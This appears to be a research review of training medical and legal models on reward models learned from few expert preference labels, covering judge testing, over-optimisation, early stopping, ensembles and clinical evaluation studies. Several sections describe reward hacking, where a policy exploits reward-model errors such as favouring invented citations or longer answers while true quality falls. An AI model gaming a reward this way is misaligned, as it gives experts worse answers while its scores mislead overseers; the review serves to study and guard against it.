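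Suppose the hospital has 500 labels, trains a reward model on 400 of them, and uses the remaining 100 to test whether the model is better than an external judge. If the two differ on a fifth of the test pairs, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about nine percentage points. The hospital would probably be unable to detect a real gain of five points from training.

For most teams with up to about 500 labels, it therefore makes sense to test a strong external judge before training a reward model. If the judge agrees with the doctors nearly as often as the doctors agree with each other, and for similar reasons, training has little left to improve. If it falls short, adding a guideline or a written criterion takes less work than training, although the team will need fresh labels to test the revised judge.

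The test labels also stay useful when models change. Companies regularly replace the models behind their services, and none of the 49 studies in the smaller review examined whether a judge stays consistent over time. A hospital can test each new version on the same 500 pairs without asking its doctors for more labels, as long as it hasn't used those pairs to adjust the prompt.

Training a reward model becomes more attractive when a team has thousands of labels, when its experts' preferences are hard to put into written criteria, or when it needs millions of scores and a large judge would be too slow or expensive. Privacy alone is a weaker reason to train, because a hospital can run a large open model such as Qwen3-235B on its own computers. A team with 3,000 labels could train on 2,500, but it should keep the other 500 to test whether the reward model is better than the external judge it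 would replace.

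## Does training on a reward learned from few labels produce answers that experts prefer?

Picking the better of two answers is easier for a reward model than guiding training. In training, the policy writes thousands of new answers and moves towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that no expert has compared. A reward model that agrees with doctors on 80% of test pairs can therefore push a policy towards answers that doctors dislike.

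Nobody seems to have published a study in which experts judged answers from a policy trained on a reward learned from a few hundred or a few thousand expert preference labels. The closest clinical studies used other kinds of reward or far more labels, and their results are mixed.

### How real quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising a policy more strongly against an imperfect reward model. Their 6-billion-parameter "gold" model again stood in for people. They optimised the policy's answers against smaller reward models using either PPO or best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With more optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

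For best-of-n, the real gain followed

real gain = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. (For PPO, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.) Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted their results for values up to 60,000.

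The curve peaks at d = α / (2β). With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak gain is 1.25, reached when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers. If β doubles, the peak gain halves and comes at only 12 answers, so a team with a worse reward model gains less and has to stop using it sooner. The team can't see the peak in its training logs, because the reward model's own scores keep rising past it.

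Those were GPT-3 models, but over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

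### Why few labels make it worse

Gao and colleagues give a simple model of one cause. If the reward model's score is the true quality plus random error, and both follow normal distributions, then

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

with everything measured from the average answer. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model picks the best of 100 answers.

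| Standard deviation of the error | Score of the picked answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The answer picked by a less accurate reward model gets a higher score than the one picked by a more accurate model, but is a worse answer. Reward models trained on fewer labels make larger errors, so a small label set can produce training curves that look better than those from a large one.

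Real quality never falls in this model, so the model can't be the whole explanation. A fall requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the labels, and small label sets can easily allow such errors. Suppose the better answers in 500 pairs often cited a guideline and none of the pairs contained an invented citation. The reward model may then score any confident citation highly, even an invented one, and PPO will exploit that error long before a doctor notices it.

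Aouad and colleagues connect the number of labels to how far training should go. In their theory, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the team allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 0.1, 500 comparisons support a divergence of about 4.6, the same as picking the best of 270 answers, and 30,000 comparisons support a divergence of 8.7. Allowing a larger divergence can't raise the guaranteed limit on the gain, and it risks over-optimisation.

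By this formula, 60 times as many labels raise the limit on the gain by only 37%. That's encouraging for small teams, but nobody knows p for a hospital's questions. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of the others, so in the theory a label on one answer about warfarin gives no information about another. The experiments didn't involve training a policy. The formula supports stopping earlier when labels are few, but a team can't use it to work out exactly when to stop.

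### Early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty reduced over-optimisation no more than early stopping would have. At a given distance from the starting policy, real quality was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. With a larger policy, real quality did not peak noticeably closer to the starting policy.

The loss on held-out preference pairs may not be a reliable signal for early stopping. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model with DPO on about 1,500 samples from infertility records, then checked how often its decisions matched the patients' charts.

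| Decision | One pass through the data | Two passes | Up to ten passes, stopped by validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Ovarian stimulation protocol | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Treatment, such as standard IVF | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% |

The run that used validation loss to decide when to stop did worst. Even one pass made the model somewhat worse. The model named at least one correct initial diagnosis in 41% of cases, compared with 87% before DPO. A team with few labels should therefore check the policy's actual answers early and often.

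### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. For example, suppose five reward models all give answer A a score of 2, while four of them give answer B a 4 and the fifth gives it −1. B ranks higher by average score (3 versus 2), but A ranks higher by lowest score (2 versus −1). A also ranks higher under the third method if the multiple of the variance is large enough.

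| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 2 | −1 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | 1 |

The average favours B. The two pessimistic rules favour A, since one model's low score for B may reflect a fault that the other models missed. The paper itself argues for a single reward model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to the implicit rewards of several DPO models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds reward uncertainty into policy training and describes over-optimisation as a particular danger when data are limited.

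Pessimism can't correct a mistake that all the reward models share. If the better answers in a hospital's 500 pairs happened to be longer, five reward models trained on those pairs will probably all give long answers high scores, so even the lowest score will be high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles hold up better when their members come from different pretraining runs, but that all members still share some failures. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. An ensemble is still worth trying because it requires extra computing time rather than extra labels, but it doesn't replace a doctor's check.

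### Fresh labels

Old labels become less relevant as the policy changes, because they describe answers it no longer writes. A team that can collect 500 labels could train the reward model on 300 and collect the other 200 while the policy trains. At each of four points in training, doctors would compare 50 new answers with the starting model's. The margin of error on 50 comparisons is about 14 points, so small changes would go undetected. But if the policy wins 70% of comparisons at the first check and 40% at the last, training has clearly gone too far. The team can then return to the earlier version and add the new labels to the reward model's training data.

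It is unknown how much collecting fresh expert labels during training helps. Aouad and colleagues leave collecting labels during training to future work. Fresh labels aren't enough if the labeller is poor, as Gemma-2B's collapses in Oh and colleagues' online DPO runs showed.

### A therapy model that clinicians preferred

The most encouraging clinical result comes from Beikzadeh and colleagues, although no clinician supplied the preferences used in training. They surveyed 335 people with recent mental health problems and turned some of the responses into patient profiles. GPT-5 then played 100 of these patients. For each of 2,379 questions, it ranked five answers in the role of 50 different patients, using empathy, patient autonomy and other criteria. This produced about 119,000 rankings for each criterion, which they used to train Mistral 7B with a version of DPO that balances several goals.

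Six licensed clinicians then compared the trained model with the original on 100 new questions, without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the trained model on 64 questions. Together with the reported agreement rates, this implies that a majority preferred the original on 27 and that the clinicians were tied on 9.

The training produced answers that clinicians liked better. But GPT-5, which supplied the training preferences, also judged the results, and its one-sided verdicts greatly exaggerated the improvement. This is a good reason to use a different judge from the model that supplied the preferences.

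In the same study, a model trained only on an empathy reward won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but just 47.8% on safety, as judged by GPT-5. Adding a safety reward lowered the empathy win rate to 77.6% and raised the safety win rate to 62.6%. The clinicians never compared the trained model with a strong general-purpose one, so they might have preferred answers from such a model with a good prompt.

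Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues asked 49 physicians in Spain to choose between pairs of answers to health questions from Reddit. The answers came from the two largest Aloe models, which were trained with DPO on 276,000 medical, general and safety samples, and from the standard chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Across 695 choices, the physicians showed no significant preference in any of the six pairings of models.

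About 116 choices per pairing is too few to reliably detect a true preference of 55% to 45%. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues think that the questions were easy for all four models, so physicians chose by personal taste. Meta and Alibaba had also trained their chat models on preferences beforehand. The result is therefore weak evidence against preference training in general, but it suggests that adding medical preference data to a good model may make little difference that physicians notice.

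### The infertility study

Liu, Long and colleagues asked whether a model that scores better on automatic measures also gives answers that specialists prefer. They used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. For each patient, the model had to write out its reasoning and then make five decisions, including the treatment, the stimulation protocol and the starting hormone dose.

They first trained the model to imitate reference answers. They then trained it further with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that, like SEGA, scores each answer against its group's average. The reward came from checking four decisions against the patient's chart:

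reward = 0.2 × infertility type + 0.3 × protocol + 0.2 × dose + 0.3 × treatment

A dose within 25 units of the charted one received full credit, and a dose within 50 units received half. This reward used no preference labels, so the study is evidence about the gap between a metric and expert judgement, not about learning from few labels.

On 821 test cases, GRPO had the highest average accuracy at 77.14%, only slightly above the supervised model's 76.69%. Two specialists then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written which answer. They also saw a third answer based on the plan in the patient's chart.

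| Answer | Share of choices as best |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 51.2% |
| GRPO model | 26.2% |
| Charted plan | 22.6% |

Liu, Long and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox", but the two models were almost equally accurate, so the experts were not rejecting a clearly more accurate one. A simpler explanation for their preference is that the GRPO reward gave no credit for the reasoning, which was part of what the experts were judging.

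The specialists' ratings of individual qualities differed much less between the two models than their choices did. On a five-point scale, the supervised model averaged 4.21 for the feasibility of its treatment plans and the GRPO model averaged 4.09. For reasoning, the averages were 4.17 and 4.08. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Slightly fewer of the GRPO model's answers contained unsupported claims (15%, compared with 18.5% for the supervised model).

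Both reviewers co-wrote the paper, and their preferences differed. One preferred the supervised model to GRPO 77.5% of the time and the other 54%, which is hard to distinguish from chance on 100 cases. Much of the result therefore depends on one person's judgement at one hospital. The charted plan's poor result also doesn't show that doctors did worse than the models, because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that accompanied the plan and the model answers were more complete than a typical chart entry.

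The specialists gave the supervised model's plans nearly the same average feasibility rating whether the dose matched the chart exactly (4.23) or not (4.19). Perhaps several doses were acceptable, or perhaps the specialists were rating how sensible the plan sounded. In the second case, a policy trained on their preferences would learn to write plans that sound sensible.

### Where DPO helped on clinical tasks

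In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) used training sets closer to what a hospital could afford. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on good answers (supervised training), then continued with DPO. Each entry gives the result before training, after supervised training and after DPO.

| Task | Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
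|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | 300 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Choosing who should reply to a patient (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Spotting urgent messages (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Diagnosis and treatment questions | 4,095 | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summaries, rated from 1 to 5 | 4,500 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

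(For Mistral's choice of who should reply, the abstract gives 0.52 after supervised training and the main text 0.58.)

DPO didn't improve results on urinary infections, where supervised training had already nearly solved the task, and it didn't help Mistral spot urgent messages, but it improved the other results. Savage and colleagues suggest that wrong examples help a model learn criteria that are hard to state.

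The gain in choosing who should reply is relevant when labels are few, because DPO seems to have got more out of the same 1,300 labels. The only options were a physician or a medical assistant, so the rejected answer was always the other one and added no expert information.

However, most of these pairs don't record an expert's choice between two plausible answers. For the diagnosis questions, the rejected answer was a random wrong option from an exam. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred versions, an older Llama model wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results. The steady rise in those grades may mean only that the models learned to write more like GPT-4. Physicians graded the diagnosis answers, with 97.2% agreement, but they were checking them against a known answer. Their grades are good evidence that DPO improved accuracy, but they provide little evidence about which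 answers experts prefer.

*Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios* (Meng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is even further from a few-label test. It describes a small model trained on 267,524 medical records to correct other models' answers. Helpfulness, as scored by reward models, rose by an average of 27% to 41% on three medical datasets. Over-optimisation can raise this kind of score, so people need to check the gains. The paper reports no blinded review of the corrected answers by doctors, and Meng and colleagues say that clinical validation is still needed.

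### No comparable test with lawyers

In law, there appears to be no published study in which lawyers judged a policy after preference training. The closest result is OpenAI's report that attorneys at ten large firms preferred a custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. However, OpenAI was describing its own product, and it built the model with the legal AI company Harvey by adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law, which is a different kind of training from preference training. Harvey has since trained a model called Tenet, partly on data from human experts, and reports gains on held-out benchmark tasks.

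The research papers rely on automatic scores. In *LexReward*, reinforcement learning with the trained legal reward models raised the average score for required legal elements by 6 points over supervised training. Rewarding only the correct final answer improved that answer but left the legal basis no better or worse, much as one might expect from the infertility study.

Answer length makes automatic scores hard to trust. In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024), DPO improved most legal benchmark results, but on some tasks the scoring software mishandled the model's longer answers. In *RLearner-LLM* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o mini preferred a supervised model's wordy answers to a DPO model's shorter, more logical ones by 69 to 31. A lawyer might have disagreed with the score in both cases.

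### What an adequate test would contain

Suppose a hospital has trained a policy on 500 labels from its cardiologists. It should compare the policy with the original model, to see whether training helped, and with a strong general-purpose model that has the relevant guideline in its prompt. Adding written criteria drawn from the same 500 labels to that prompt makes the comparison fairer. A prompted model can be hard to outperform. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, a chatbot built without programming gave better answers than specialists did about a rare heart disease.

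The judges should be cardiologists who didn't supply the training labels. Otherwise the test may show only that the policy has learned a few people's habits. At least three should judge each case, and the hospital should publish each judge's results separately, since an average can hide a split like the one in the infertility study. The cases must be new, preferably from later months or another hospital. Answers should appear in random order and in the same format, without the models' names.

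The judges should choose the better answer overall, then say whether either is unsafe and what each leaves out. Someone should check the facts separately. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated 100 responses to real clinical questions, and their satisfaction was unrelated to the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited. Results should be reported separately for cases where the trained policy's answer was longer.

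About 200 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40%. Detecting a preference of 55% to 45% with the same chance takes about 780 cases. With 200 cases, three judges and two comparisons per case, the hospital needs 1,200 judgements. At $25 each, they cost $30,000, more than twice the price of the 500 training labels. Beikzadeh and colleagues paid their clinicians $300 an hour, and at that rate the judgements would cost twice as much.

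A cheaper first step, at $5,000, is to compare only the trained policy and the prompted model. Several cardiologists divide the 200 cases among themselves, and each case gets one judgement. If the trained policy clearly loses, the hospital can use the prompted model and skip the larger test.
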